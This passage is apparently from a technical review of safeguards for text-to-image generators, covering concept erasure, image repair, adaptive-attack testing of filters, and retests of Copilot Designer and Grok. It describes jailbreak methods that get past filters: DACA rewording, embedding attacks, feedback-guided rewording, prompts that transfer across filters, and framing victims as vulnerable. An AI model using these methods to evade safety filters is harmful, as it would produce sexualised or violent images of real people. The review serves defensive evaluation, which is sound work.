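Φ is the original model's noise prediction and Φ_θ is the retrained model's. c_tar is the concept to remove, and c_sur is the surrogate that replaces it. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, developers might use "painting" as the surrogate. A request for a Van Gogh would then produce an ordinary painting, without a classifier having to recognise the request first.

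Other methods avoid retraining and so need less computation. *TEA* (2026) divides them into those that edit the weights in one direct calculation and those that steer the model during each generation. Adversarial prompts still get past both kinds, and steering adds computation to every request. The effects of retraining last, but it can make unrelated images worse.

How well removal works depends on how the prompt is worded. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, mention a model that was supposed to forget churches but lost only features such as steeples, so the buildings were still recognisable. They also tested ESD, a well-known removal method. It removed 84.2% of the nudity that the original model drew on one set of attack prompts from *SneakyPrompt*, but only 63.9% on the sexual prompts in I2P. Many of the I2P prompts suggest nudity through references to classical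 art instead of explicit words. A model that had lost the concept would not have drawn nudity from either kind of prompt.

One reason may be that the training covers too little of the concept. According to *AEGIS* (2026), most methods represent a concept by a single instance, such as the word "nudity". The model unlearns that instance, but related prompts can still bring the concept back.

### Searching for what remains

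Adversarially trained removal looks for these leftovers and removes them too. Yin and colleagues describe it as two stages that alternate:

1. Find an embedding c_adv that minimises the average of ‖n − Φ_θ(z_t, t, c_adv)‖².
2. Change the weights θ so that c_adv no longer evokes the concept.

In the first stage, z_t comes from adding known noise n to a picture of the prohibited concept. If the retrained model can predict n well when given c_adv, the embedding still evokes the concept. The second stage removes that association, and the search starts again.

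This search isn't limited to real words, so it can find weaknesses that no attacker has used yet, whereas a filter trained on recorded attacks learns only from existing prompts. In principle, that makes the search the most promising of these methods for stopping new attacks.

A thorough search takes a lot of computation, however, because the first stage averages over many combinations of noise and step. Yin and colleagues compared searches on models from which they had only partly removed a concept. They scored a search higher the more strongly its pictures resembled the concept. For nudity, a search with 100 noise samples scored 26.16 and one with a single sample scored 22.64, so using fewer samples gives the second stage poorer material. Their own method adds a term that keeps c_adv close in meaning to the concept, which raised the single-sample score to 23.42 and closed less than a quarter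 of the gap.

The whole method takes about four minutes per concept. That would be fast enough to respond to a newly discovered harm, although a service would still need to test the changed model before releasing it.

The other drawback is lower image quality. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a significant loss when its method, AdvUnlearn, adds adversarial training to concept removal. To limit this loss, AdvUnlearn penalizes changes to the results of a selected set of ordinary prompts. It also retrains the text encoder instead of the denoising network, which makes the model more robust and preserves quality better. Other diffusion models can use the same retrained encoder.

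The tradeoff between removing a concept robustly and preserving others remains. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the rival method RECE was slightly more robust than the paper's own method to Ring-A-Bell, an automated attack on concept removal, but did more damage to general concepts. Part of the difficulty is that prohibited and permitted images share features. Zhang and colleagues point out that skin texture appears in both nudes and ordinary portraits. *AEGIS* calls robust removal without a loss of other abilities "a central, unsolved problem".

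Attacks on removal are also no longer limited to prompts. *VisualErase* (2026) describes attacks that optimise an embedding directly, and others that use visual probes with no text. Users of hosted services normally can't submit an embedding, so the embedding attacks matter mainly for models that people can download. But they show that a retrained model can keep the ability to draw something after the obvious prompts for it stop working.

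### Repairing the picture before delivery

*Disciplined Diffusion* scores the prompt's embedding. If the score suggests harm, it finds the harmful part of the image and blurs it, without removing anything the model has learned.

To calculate the score, a small network rearranges the embeddings so that harmful prompts lie near other harmful ones and harmless prompts near other harmless ones. The training objective is

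L = −log[e^(−d_same/τ) / (e^(−d_same/τ) + e^(−d_other/τ))]

where d_same is the distance to the nearest examples with the same label, d_other is the distance to the nearest examples with the other label, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. A second small network turns a new prompt's distances from both groups into a score.

When a prompt is suspicious, the model generates a draft image that the user doesn't see. The program alters one patch of the image at a time and measures how much less the image resembles the harmful concept. It then blurs the patches where alterations reduced the resemblance most.

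On four collections of existing attack prompts, Zhang and colleagues report that this removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the nudity. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only slightly, from 24.56 to 24.45. But the removal figure counts exposed body parts across all the pictures, not successful attacks. When the researchers ran a safety checker at its default setting, it still rated 14% to 20% of the pictures harmful, a measure much closer to an attack success rate.

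Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. The complete system removed 99.5% of the nudity on the *SneakyPrompt* collection in the main test, but 92.8% on the same collection in a comparison of its components. The score flagged about 99% of the *SneakyPrompt* prompts, so a version that blocked every flagged prompt should have removed almost all of the nudity, but it removed only 74.5%. Without an explanation for these differences, the highest figures deserve little weight.

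Zhang and colleagues argue that repairing pictures also gives attackers less feedback, because there is no refusal notice to show where the filter's boundary is. This is doubtful, since a blurred patch is easy to see and the rest of the picture shows the attacker how close the request came to succeeding.

Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, repair the picture while the model is still drawing it. Recognisable shapes usually appear after 70% to 80% of the denoising, so their system checks the last two steps. It decodes the latent into a rough picture, and a classifier called the auditor decides whether this shows nudity or violence and where. If it does, a second image model draws five replacements for that region. The auditor scores each one:

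u = max(0, S − S₀ − 0.01) × [P ≥ τ_P] × [F ≥ τ_F] × B

S and S₀ are the safety scores with and without the repair. P is visual quality, F is faithfulness to the prompt, and each bracket equals 1 if the score reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise. B is the auditor's confidence that the repair suppresses the harmful content. The repair with the highest u goes back into the latent, and generation continues.

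If every repair scores zero, the system keeps the original picture, including the part the auditor flagged. This protects image quality, but it is an odd choice for a safeguard. A service could refuse the request instead.

Training the repair model took some trouble. It first learned from about 2,000 examples of unsafe regions with safe replacements. The next stage used

L = ln(1 + e^(−yβ(g − δ))), with g = ℓ_ref − ℓ_θ

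where ℓ_θ is the model's error in reconstructing the masked region, ℓ_ref is the error of a frozen copy, y is +1 for safe pictures and −1 for unsafe ones, δ is a running baseline and β sets the steepness. The model therefore gains by reconstructing safe regions well and unsafe regions badly. Under an earlier objective it filled the region with plain blue, and later it learned to smudge. The researchers had to add further penalties before it drew clothing.

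They tested the system with five automated attacks: *SneakyPrompt*, MMA, PGJ, DACA and Ring-A-Bell. Some search for replacement words, and others use a language model to reword the request. Dhoot and colleagues report a reduction for every combination of attack and image model, and give these examples:

| Image model | Attack | Attack success, undefended | With GuardPaint | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
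| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% | 74% |
| SDXL | MMA | 5.25% | 3.92% | 25% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA | 4.25% | 2.44% | 43% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% | 15% |

The defence worked well on the oldest model but much less well on the others. The paper describes 3.92% as near zero, which overstates the improvement, since the figure started at 5.25%.

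The undefended figures come from *JailbreakDiffBench*, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, not a new run. The two sets of figures probably cover different numbers of prompts, because the undefended ones are all multiples of 0.25%, as they would be with 400 prompts, and the defended ones aren't. If each figure covered about 400 prompts, the reductions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be far too large for chance. Chance could then explain any one of the other three reductions, but it is less likely to explain a reduction in every combination.

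Scores for image quality and match to the prompt stayed within 0.05 of the undefended models' scores. On the newer models, some failed repairs left blurred or incoherent regions. The larger drawback is time, since repairs typically add seven to eight seconds per checked step on the two older models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. Images the auditor accepts need only the quick check.

The auditor's accuracy also limits the whole system. In its own test, the auditor missed 22% of pictures with nudity and 11% of those with violence. Dhoot and colleagues did not test attacks designed to deceive the auditor, which they list as an open threat. They also expect to have to recalibrate its thresholds as new kinds of attack appear, so this defence needs targeted updates too.

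### Split requests and permitted parts

The tests of *PromptSafe*, *Disciplined Diffusion* and *GuardPaint* all used single prompts rather than requests split over several turns. Research on concept removal has a similar focus, since the attacks that Yin and colleagues review alter a prompt or an embedding, not a conversation.

The closest test is probably DACA, the "divide-and-conquer attack", in which a language model describes the prohibited scene in innocent terms. The attack still uses a single prompt, but that prompt resembles the text that a chat service's memory might produce from a split request. GuardPaint cut the number of successful DACA attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by about three quarters. A check on the picture should help here, because the attack succeeds only if the picture shows nudity or violence.

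The two defences that score the prompt are more likely to have trouble with split requests. If PromptSafe's gating network rates the combined text as harmless, γ falls towards zero and the model draws almost as if it had no defence. Zhao and colleagues' memory scanner failed in a similar situation, when the combined text described a prohibited scene without naming it. The prompt score in Disciplined Diffusion could fail in the same way, and the program would then skip the search for a region to blur. It would be useful to test either defence on the conversations from Zhao and colleagues' study.

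A split request may also involve editing an existing picture. PromptSafe applies its safety vectors to generation from text and leaves inpainting, or redrawing part of a picture, to future work.

Concept removal can work without recognising the request, but only if there is a suitable concept to remove. The fabricated political pictures that Choi and colleagues studied may not have one, because a politician and an extremist flag each have legitimate uses and only the combination is prohibited. A model that can draw both and follow instructions can usually draw them together. Changing the weights also affects everyone who uses that version of the model, whereas a filter can allow the flag in one picture and block it in another.

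The same problem limits the repair methods. Dhoot and colleagues note that their three categories don't cover harmful stereotypes or discriminatory imagery, and that the auditor wouldn't react to these however severe. In the picture stories Leng and colleagues tested, the individual images might contain no unsafe region to repair.

All of these defences also require access to the image model's internals. Concept removal changes the weights, and training a safety vector means calculating how the vector affects the model's noise predictions. GuardPaint leaves the weights unchanged but has to read and change the latent during generation. A company that runs its own model can do all of this, but one that rents a model through an API usually receives only finished images, so it would depend on the supplier to apply these defences.

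A user who downloads a model controls the software and can leave out a safety vector or an auditor. Removed concepts are harder to restore because the change is in the weights, but having the weights also lets the user run the embedding attacks that *VisualErase* describes.

Even a company with full access may have to repeat the work when it changes models. The vectors that *PromptSafe* trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked well on version 1.5, which has the same text encoder. They were less effective on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, whose encoders produce embeddings of a different size.

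## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

Most of the attack success rates reported for these defences come from attacks that were not adapted to get past them. A rate of 12% could mean that a skilled attacker studied the defence for weeks and mostly failed, or that someone spent an afternoon replaying old prompts. To compare two defences, a reader has to know how hard the attacker tried against each.

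### Five strengths of evidence

A static test, which runs a defence against a fixed set of attack prompts, is the weakest kind of evidence in common use. It can show that a defence is bad, because attackers can reuse any prompts the filter misses. A good result is much less informative, because the attackers had no chance to adapt to the defence.

A stronger test runs an existing automated attack against the defended system. When the defence blocks a prompt, the attack keeps searching, but it can adapt only in the ways its designers built in. The test is stronger still if someone reads how the defence works and redesigns the attack around its weak points.

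An attacker with full knowledge has the defence's code, weights and thresholds, and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the defence's score. Few outsiders have this much access to a commercial service. Security researchers test against such attackers anyway, following an 1883 principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design.

The last kind of evidence comes from skilled human testers, who can invent an approach that no program was searching for. This order is only rough, because a few testers with one afternoon may find less than a good automated search, and an attack designed with full knowledge of one component may not account for the others.

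| Attacker | Image defences tested this way |
|---|---|
| Replays old prompts | Translation with the political image policy; think-twice prompting; the monitor for hateful picture stories; Disciplined Diffusion; PromptSafe on the MMA prompts |
| Runs an existing attack against the defence | Memory scanner; caption check; the comparison of six image filters; GuardPaint, at most |
| Knows the defence fully | PromptSafe's gating network |

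The query counts changed, so Zhao and colleagues must have rerun their attack with the memory scanner in place, but they don't describe redesigning it. They had built the attack to beat filters that read one message at a time. An attacker who knew about the scanner would try to beat a filter that reads the combined text, and would probably succeed more often than the 27.7% reported.

Choi and colleagues gave their combined defence an easier test, using 240 disguised prompts they had written for services without it. Nobody revised the prompts in response to either layer, so the final rate of 11.67% applies only to prompts that weren't adapted to the defence.

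### How much the choice of attack matters

In the same study, Choi and colleagues measured how much tuning can add to their attack by comparing the version tuned to each service with one whose main setting was chosen at random.

| Service | Random setting | Tuned setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.92% | 86.25% |
| GPT-5 | 25.42% | 68.33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.67% | 76.25% |

Tuning the prompts multiplied the attack's success rate by 2.4 to 3.1. It might help less against the translation step, which removes much of what the attack was tuning. But it isn't safe to assume that an attacker who tuned prompts for the undefended services wouldn't retune them after the defence went live.

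On the 121 requests that involved an object or gesture, three older attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 0%, 4.96% and 8.26% of the time, while the new attack succeeded 87.60% of the time. A developer who had tested with only the older three would have concluded that the political safeguards were nearly unbeatable. The older attacks did worse partly because they tend to lose the politician's identity or the political meaning, so they often failed even when the filter let them through.

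Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread when they ran six attacks against the same pair of OpenAI filters. On their larger prompt set, the attacks' success rates ranged from 3.3% to 32.3%, so a researcher who tested only one attack could have reported either number as the filters' failure rate.

Their results also show that static tests can overstate how well a defence works. When they sent the finished prompts through the same filters a second time, the attack success rate fell from 32.3% to 26.3% on the larger set and from 28.7% to 21.3% on the smaller one, although only the image model's random starting noise had changed. These drops are about as large as the ones the memory scanner produced in its live test.

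Anyone who replays previously successful attacks against a new filter should therefore replay them against the old filter too. Otherwise, attacks that fail by chance will be counted as blocked by the new filter. Choi and colleagues' translation step removed 79% of the successes on GPT-4o, which is far too many to attribute to chance, but chance alone could easily explain a smaller improvement.

### Retesting defences for language models

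The most thorough evidence that defences can stop old attacks but fail against adapted ones comes from text systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences for language models, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 withstood them.

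Existing kinds of attack were enough for the researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defence, adapted it, and gave it a large computing budget. All the automated methods repeat the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results and keeping what helped. The researchers then checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that the search had not just exploited a flaw in the scoring program.

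Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model focused on its user's instructions when it reads untrusted material. The attack success rate was as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks, but it was above 95% for both defences when a search adapted the attacks to the defence.

The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. These are counts rather than rates, so they don't show which defence was harder to beat. The participants succeeded on every scenario used for the competition, while the static attack succeeded on none.

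A third defence, RPO, adds an optimised instruction meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Two automated attacks beat it 98% and 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues add that the same kinds of attack worked with these prompt-based defences as without them. An optimised instruction could block a fixed set of prompts, but it hadn't taught the model to recognise other harmful ones.

### What carries over to image generators

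The reasoning carries over completely, since an adaptive attacker can fall back on the old prompts for pictures as easily as for text.

The result for RPO should also lower expectations for think-twice prompting, which stopped 97% of a set of attacks collected beforehand. Think-twice prompting may hold up better because it asks the model to judge the picture, which RPO didn't. Until someone attacks it directly, the 97% calls for the same caution as the near-zero attack success rates that the text defences reported before they were retested.

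The percentages for language models don't carry over to image services. An attack on a language model succeeds when the model writes the forbidden text or takes the forbidden action. An attack on an image service has to get a request past the prompt filter, keep enough of its meaning for the model to draw what the attacker wants, and then get the picture past the image filter. Changes that help a request pass the prompt filter often remove some of that meaning. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, while image services use several together.

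Query budgets also differ between language models and image generators. One well-known automated attack on language models uses 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find one short string of text. Generating that many images one after another, at ten seconds each, would take about a month. An attacker can do much of this work on a private copy of an open model, but not on a service that charges for images and can close accounts.

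Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence which falls to a day of ordinary GPU time offers no true security. That standard is right for judging a claim of robustness, but too strict for judging whether a defence is useful to an image service, where many of the harms come one picture at a time. A filter that requires fifty tries for each gory image would prevent a lot of them, even if a patient attacker always succeeds eventually. For a single picture that could start a riot, the stricter standard seems correct.

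It is also unclear whether programs or people are better at testing these defences. In older research on image classifiers, simple algorithms broke defences far more effectively than any person, but with language models, expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks. Image generators take text as input, which suggests they will behave more like language models, but a careful tester would use both programs and people.

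### Prompts that pass more than one filter

Outsiders usually can't see which filter a service runs, which would protect the service well if a prompt tuned against one filter failed against the others. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, using an automated attack called OptJail. They tuned prompts, mostly for sexual content, against one of three language-model filters, then sent them unchanged to the other two.

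| Filter the prompts had to pass | Tuned on ShieldLM | Tuned on GPT-4.1 | Tuned on DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM | 99.0% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

Every transfer rate is 80% or higher, and the attacker lost little by tuning prompts on a different filter. Against DeepSeek-V3, prompts tuned for it passed 87.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% and 80.0% for prompts tuned on other filters. These figures count only prompts that got past the text filter, so they are higher than full attack success rates would be.

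A service that has just been attacked probably couldn't stop the attack by switching its prompt filter to another company's language model. Adding that model as a second filter may also help less than its detection rate when used alone suggests, because the two filters would miss many of the same prompts.

Without further tuning, 84.0% of the prompts also got through OpenAI's DALL·E 3, a complete product with unknown safeguards. That model is old, and the rate may be quite different today. Zhao and colleagues also saw transfer to newer products, with prompts from a simulated service working about half the time on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Layering filters doesn't remove the problem, since *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search which adapts to stacked filters can still pass them at high rates.

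Without the false positive rate, the worst filter in the OptJail study would have looked like the best. This filter, a small text classifier, let through only 31.0% of the attack prompts, while the other five let through between 83.5% and 99.0%. But it flagged 68.9% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions, almost the same as the 69.0% of attacks it blocked, so on this kind of writing its refusals were almost useless for telling whether a prompt was harmful.

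The study also shows why testing a defence with an existing attack may not be enough, even if that attack adapts to the filter. *SneakyPrompt* and OptJail both adapted to ShieldLM, but *SneakyPrompt*'s prompts passed 8.9% of the time and OptJail's passed 99.0% of the time. A developer who had only *SneakyPrompt*, the older attack, would have reported that ShieldLM blocked most attack prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested OptJail against three safeguards inside the image model that steer the picture away from sexual content without refusing the request. They changed only the attack's stopping rule, so that it continued until a prohibited image appeared. The attack beat the three safeguards 59.5%, 82.5% and 90.5% of the time, with an average of about 3 to 13 queries depending on the safeguard. This comes closer to testing a redesigned attack than most tests of image defences do.

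### Counting the tries

An attack success rate should be reported with its query budget, and the effect of the budget is easy to underestimate. Suppose an update cuts an attacker's chance of success per try, p, from 2% to 1%. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Tries allowed | Chance of success at 2% per try | At 1% per try |
|---|---|---|
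| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

The update nearly halves the attacker's chance of success over 12 tries, cuts it by about a quarter over 100, and barely changes it over 500. All four rows describe the same update, so a company could report whichever one suited it. The expected number of tries needed to succeed is a fairer summary, because it doubles from 50 to 100 in every row.

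Real tries aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate how often an attack succeeds. In the OptJail results, the attack succeeded on 63% of requests within 5 tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 18%, and the attack would have succeeded on 86% of requests within 10 tries and practically 100% within 50. It actually succeeded on 78% within 10 tries and 99% within 50.

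The most likely reason is that some requests are harder than others. The easy ones succeed early, so those left after five tries are mostly hard. Suppose, for example, that half of all requests have a 4% chance of success per try and the other half have none, which still averages 2%. After 12 tries, 19.4% would have succeeded, close to the 21.5% in the table. After 100 tries, 49.2% would have succeeded instead of 86.7%, and more tries could never raise the total above 50%.

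Attackers can get more prompts past a filter when they learn from its responses. Chen and colleagues had a language model reword requests repeatedly, and 47.0% of the prompts eventually passed the text filter when the model wasn't told how the filter had responded. When it was told, 91.5% passed, with fewer queries. Some filters return a written reason for each refusal, and OptJail used those reasons where it could get them. A test should therefore give its attacker exactly the information the service would reveal. If the attacker gets detailed explanations when real users see only a failure notice, the defence will look weaker than it is.

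In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, allowing the attacker more queries kept raising the chance of getting a picture once. But beyond about 20 queries, the finished prompts became less reusable, probably because the search had fitted them to one particular random starting point. Reusability matters to a service because a prompt that works for everyone can spread on a forum. A test could report both how often an attack succeeds once and how often the finished prompt works again.

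Papers also differ in what they count as an attempt. Zhao and colleagues count messages, and their attack needs several messages for one picture. Other papers count complete prompts. A budget of 20 can therefore mean 20 chances at a picture when prompts are counted, but only three or four when messages are counted.

### A protocol for testing an update

To measure how much retraining after an attack has improved a prompt filter, developers first need to hold out whole attack families. If they know of four, they can train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each family has been held out once. They must also remove every variant of the held-out family from the training data, including any that a language model generated from its examples. They should judge the filter by the worst of the four results, because an attacker will pick the family it handles worst and an average would hide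 that weakness.

The developers freeze the filter before the attacks begin. The attackers should be people who didn't build the defence, and they need a description of how it works and time to redesign their attack. They also need the same budget against the old filter as against the new one, or the comparison will mix the effect of the update with the effect of extra effort. If the developers patch the filter during the test, they have to start again because they are now testing a different filter.

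An evaluation should report the attacker's success rate after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 tries instead of a single rate, and define what counts as a try. It should also include the requests on which every try failed. The average number of queries per success leaves these out, so it can fall when a defence makes the hard requests impossible.

Before any of this, the developers set both filters to the same false positive rate, measured on legitimate prompts that neither filter saw in training, including some that resemble the attack. For a defence with several layers, this rate should count legitimate requests that fail at any stage, from the first check to the finished picture.

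Confidence intervals are easy to calculate but often missing. Even if none of 240 requests succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the usual rule of dividing three by the number of tests. Testing a larger number of different requests, with fewer repeats of each, narrows the interval most.

Somebody also has to check the judge, the model or person that decides whether a picture is prohibited. If people label a sample of pictures, the developers can correct the measured rate:

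true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of prohibited pictures that the judge recognises and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly calls prohibited. GPT-4o recognised 93.7% of the prohibited pictures in Zhao and colleagues' check and made no false accusations, so their 32.3% would become 34.5%. That hardly matters. False accusations matter far more when a defence is good. If 1% of pictures are really prohibited and the same judge wrongly accuses 1% of the rest, it will report about 1.9%, and half of the "successes" will be its own mistakes.

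A company can afford all of this testing. Trying each of 240 requests 100 times on both the old filter and the new one takes at most 48,000 images, which one machine could generate in under six days at ten seconds per image. The main expense is finding skilled people to redesign the attack.

### What JailbreakDiffBench covers

*JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, meets some of these requirements. Its human-labelled data includes 10,000 harmless prompts and 6,000 harmless pictures, and the benchmark reports a false positive rate for every filter. It also runs five automated attacks on complete systems, which combine each of seven image models with a prompt filter and an image filter.

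Its check of the automated judge against human annotators is also useful. Across the 35 combinations of model and attack, the success rate that the annotators confirmed was never above the automated rate and never more than half a percentage point below it. The human rate could never be higher if the annotators reviewed only the pictures the judge had flagged, and in that case the check would not measure how many prohibited pictures the judge missed.

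The benchmark also reports how often prompts get past the filters separately from how often they produce a prohibited picture, and the two rates differ widely. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.00% of the prompts from one attack, DACA, got past both filters, but only 8.25% produced a prohibited picture.

The tests of individual prompt filters are static. They use ready-made prompts from MMA, an attack that produces prompts for sexual content, and these prompts are a strange choice. The table compares how often several filters caught the MMA prompts with how often they caught undisguised sexual prompts.

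| Prompt filter | Undisguised sexual prompts caught | MMA attack prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given examples | 84.3% | 97.1% | 6.7% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 86.9% | 98.1% | 14.6% |
| DistilBERT text checker | 75.6% | 98.2% | 2.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 69.7% | 70.7% | 0.1% |

All five caught more of the disguised prompts than of the undisguised ones, and so did every other filter with results on both except a simple word list. The two groups contain different requests, so the MMA prompts may just be more explicit underneath. The disguise may also make them easier to catch, because MMA's prompts often contain strings of random-looking words that a filter can learn to notice without understanding the request. That would make them a weak test. Jin and colleagues read GPT-4o's 99.1% as robust resistance to jailbreaks,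 but GPT-4o also flags more than half of all harmless prompts, so the figure doesn't justify that description.

The detection rates don't give a fair ranking either, because each filter runs at its own threshold. The benchmark also measures the probability that a filter scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. OpenAI's moderation service has the highest result, 0.93, although it caught only 43.8% of the harmful prompts. GPT-4o scores 0.68. At an equal false positive rate, OpenAI's service would probably have done much better.

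The main results don't include attack families held out from training, a second round of attacks after an update, or success rates at different budgets. They also lack confidence intervals, which would have prevented some overinterpretation. The highest attack success rate in the benchmark, 8.25%, is 33 successes in 400 requests, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 11%. *SneakyPrompt*'s success rates on the seven image models all lie between 6.75% and 8.25%, so the benchmark doesn't show which model is safest against that attack.

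## Filter updates in commercial services

A company can run its old and new filters side by side and count what each lets through, but outsiders can only retest the product after a change. Journalists did this after Microsoft adjusted its image generator in 2024 and after X restricted Grok in 2026, and both times they could still generate some of the kinds of images that had caused complaints.

### Microsoft's Copilot Designer

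Copilot Designer made pictures with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, spent several months testing it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. On 6 March 2024 he warned the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and Microsoft's board in letters that the tool produced offensive and harmful pictures too easily. Fortune (2024) published the Associated Press report on his letters.

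By 8 March, Microsoft had changed the tool. The Decoder (2024), citing the broadcaster CNBC, reports that it now refused prompts including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty". It also refused to draw children or teenagers as assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they would lose access after repeated violations. But it still produced images of violent car crashes, and of Disney characters in breach of copyright. Stuff (2024) also reported that the tool could still produce questionable images.

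The blocked phrases were ordinary expressions, not disguised requests, that had reportedly led the generator to draw disturbing scenes. Like any blocklist, this one misses other wordings of the same idea. It also blocks poster requests from campaigners on either side of the abortion debate. But a company under pressure to fix the problem within days has few faster options.

The coverage gives examples of what still worked but no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

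### xAI's restrictions on Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own app and website and also replies publicly to users on Musk's social network X. Its image generator launched in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, according to Fortune (2026), Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted, and many of these requests were to put women in revealing clothes.

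The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". The researchers used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and by its estimates 2% of the images showed people aged 18 or younger.

X made its first change on 9 January 2026, when it limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to a second report in Fortune (2026). This restricted who could use the tool but did not change its filters. The restriction was also incomplete, since Quartz reported that non-paying users could still edit images on X.

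The filter change came on 14 January. Storey, in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*, quotes X's statement that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users including subscribers. X also promised to block pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes in countries where such pictures are illegal, both through the Grok account and "in Grok in X". The statement does not mention the separate Grok app or website.

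WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* soon reported that X itself seemed more restricted, but that Grok's app and website still produced "undress" images in retests by researchers, WIRED and other journalists. Some users said they could no longer make such images.

The limited scope of the announcement doesn't explain every failure. TechSpot cites tests by The Verge in the UK, where the location block applied and some requests got a refusal message. The Verge's reporters could still use free accounts on X's apps or websites to undress and sexualise photographs of real women.

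The most systematic test came from Reuters. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot a series of prompts after X had announced its restrictions. Malwarebytes summarises the counts:

| Round of testing | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second | 43 | 29 | 67% |

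In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the picture. Competing systems refused the same prompts, so such requests were not especially hard to block.

These results are strong evidence that the chatbot's safeguards were poor, because the reporters asked openly and did not need prompt splitting or recursive rewriting. They are much weaker evidence about what the January change achieved, because both rounds took place after the announcement and there is no matching test from before it. The share fell by 14 percentage points between the rounds, but if nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The two rounds may also have used different prompts.

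According to Reuters, the changes blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts. The problem could have looked solved to someone who saw only those posts. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after the announcement, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, called it "a welcome development" but continued its investigation.

Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January, and its formal investigation covers whether X met its legal duties, including those to assess the risk of illegal content, take appropriate steps to keep people from seeing it, and remove it quickly. A finding either way wouldn't establish an attack success rate, because a company could fail in those duties with a fairly good filter or meet them with an imperfect one. Ofcom was still reporting on the case nine months later, in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*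 (2026).

In July, the security company Mindgard found another way past Grok's safeguards. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a simple prompt already used successfully on ChatGPT also got sexual and violent images from Grok, without explicitly asking for them. The January change concerned photographs of real people, so this jailbreak didn't retest it. The prompt worked on both companies' services, much as prompts tuned on one text filter passed others in Chen, Lin and colleagues' experiments.

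### What OpenAI reports about its safeguards

OpenAI publishes more detail in the system cards for its image models. Its March 2025 addendum for GPT-4o describes refusals by the chat model, a prompt filter and an image filter, and the later cards describe much the same layers.

OpenAI tested the filters with and without the chat model's refusals on three sets of conversations.

| Test set | No violation, filters only | With chat refusals | Permitted requests fulfilled, filters only | With chat refusals |
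|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Written by a program | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Based on real use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The violation rate was highest on the prompts based on real use, at about 7%, even though that set wasn't designed to beat the filters. OpenAI chose those prompts from across its safety categories, so the figure isn't the violation rate for ordinary requests. The chat model's refusals made almost no difference on these prompts. They helped most with violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where they raised the share without a violation from 91.4% to 95.2% on 1,266 examples from outside testers, but the share of permitted requests that the system fulfilled fell from 91.7% to 79.5%.

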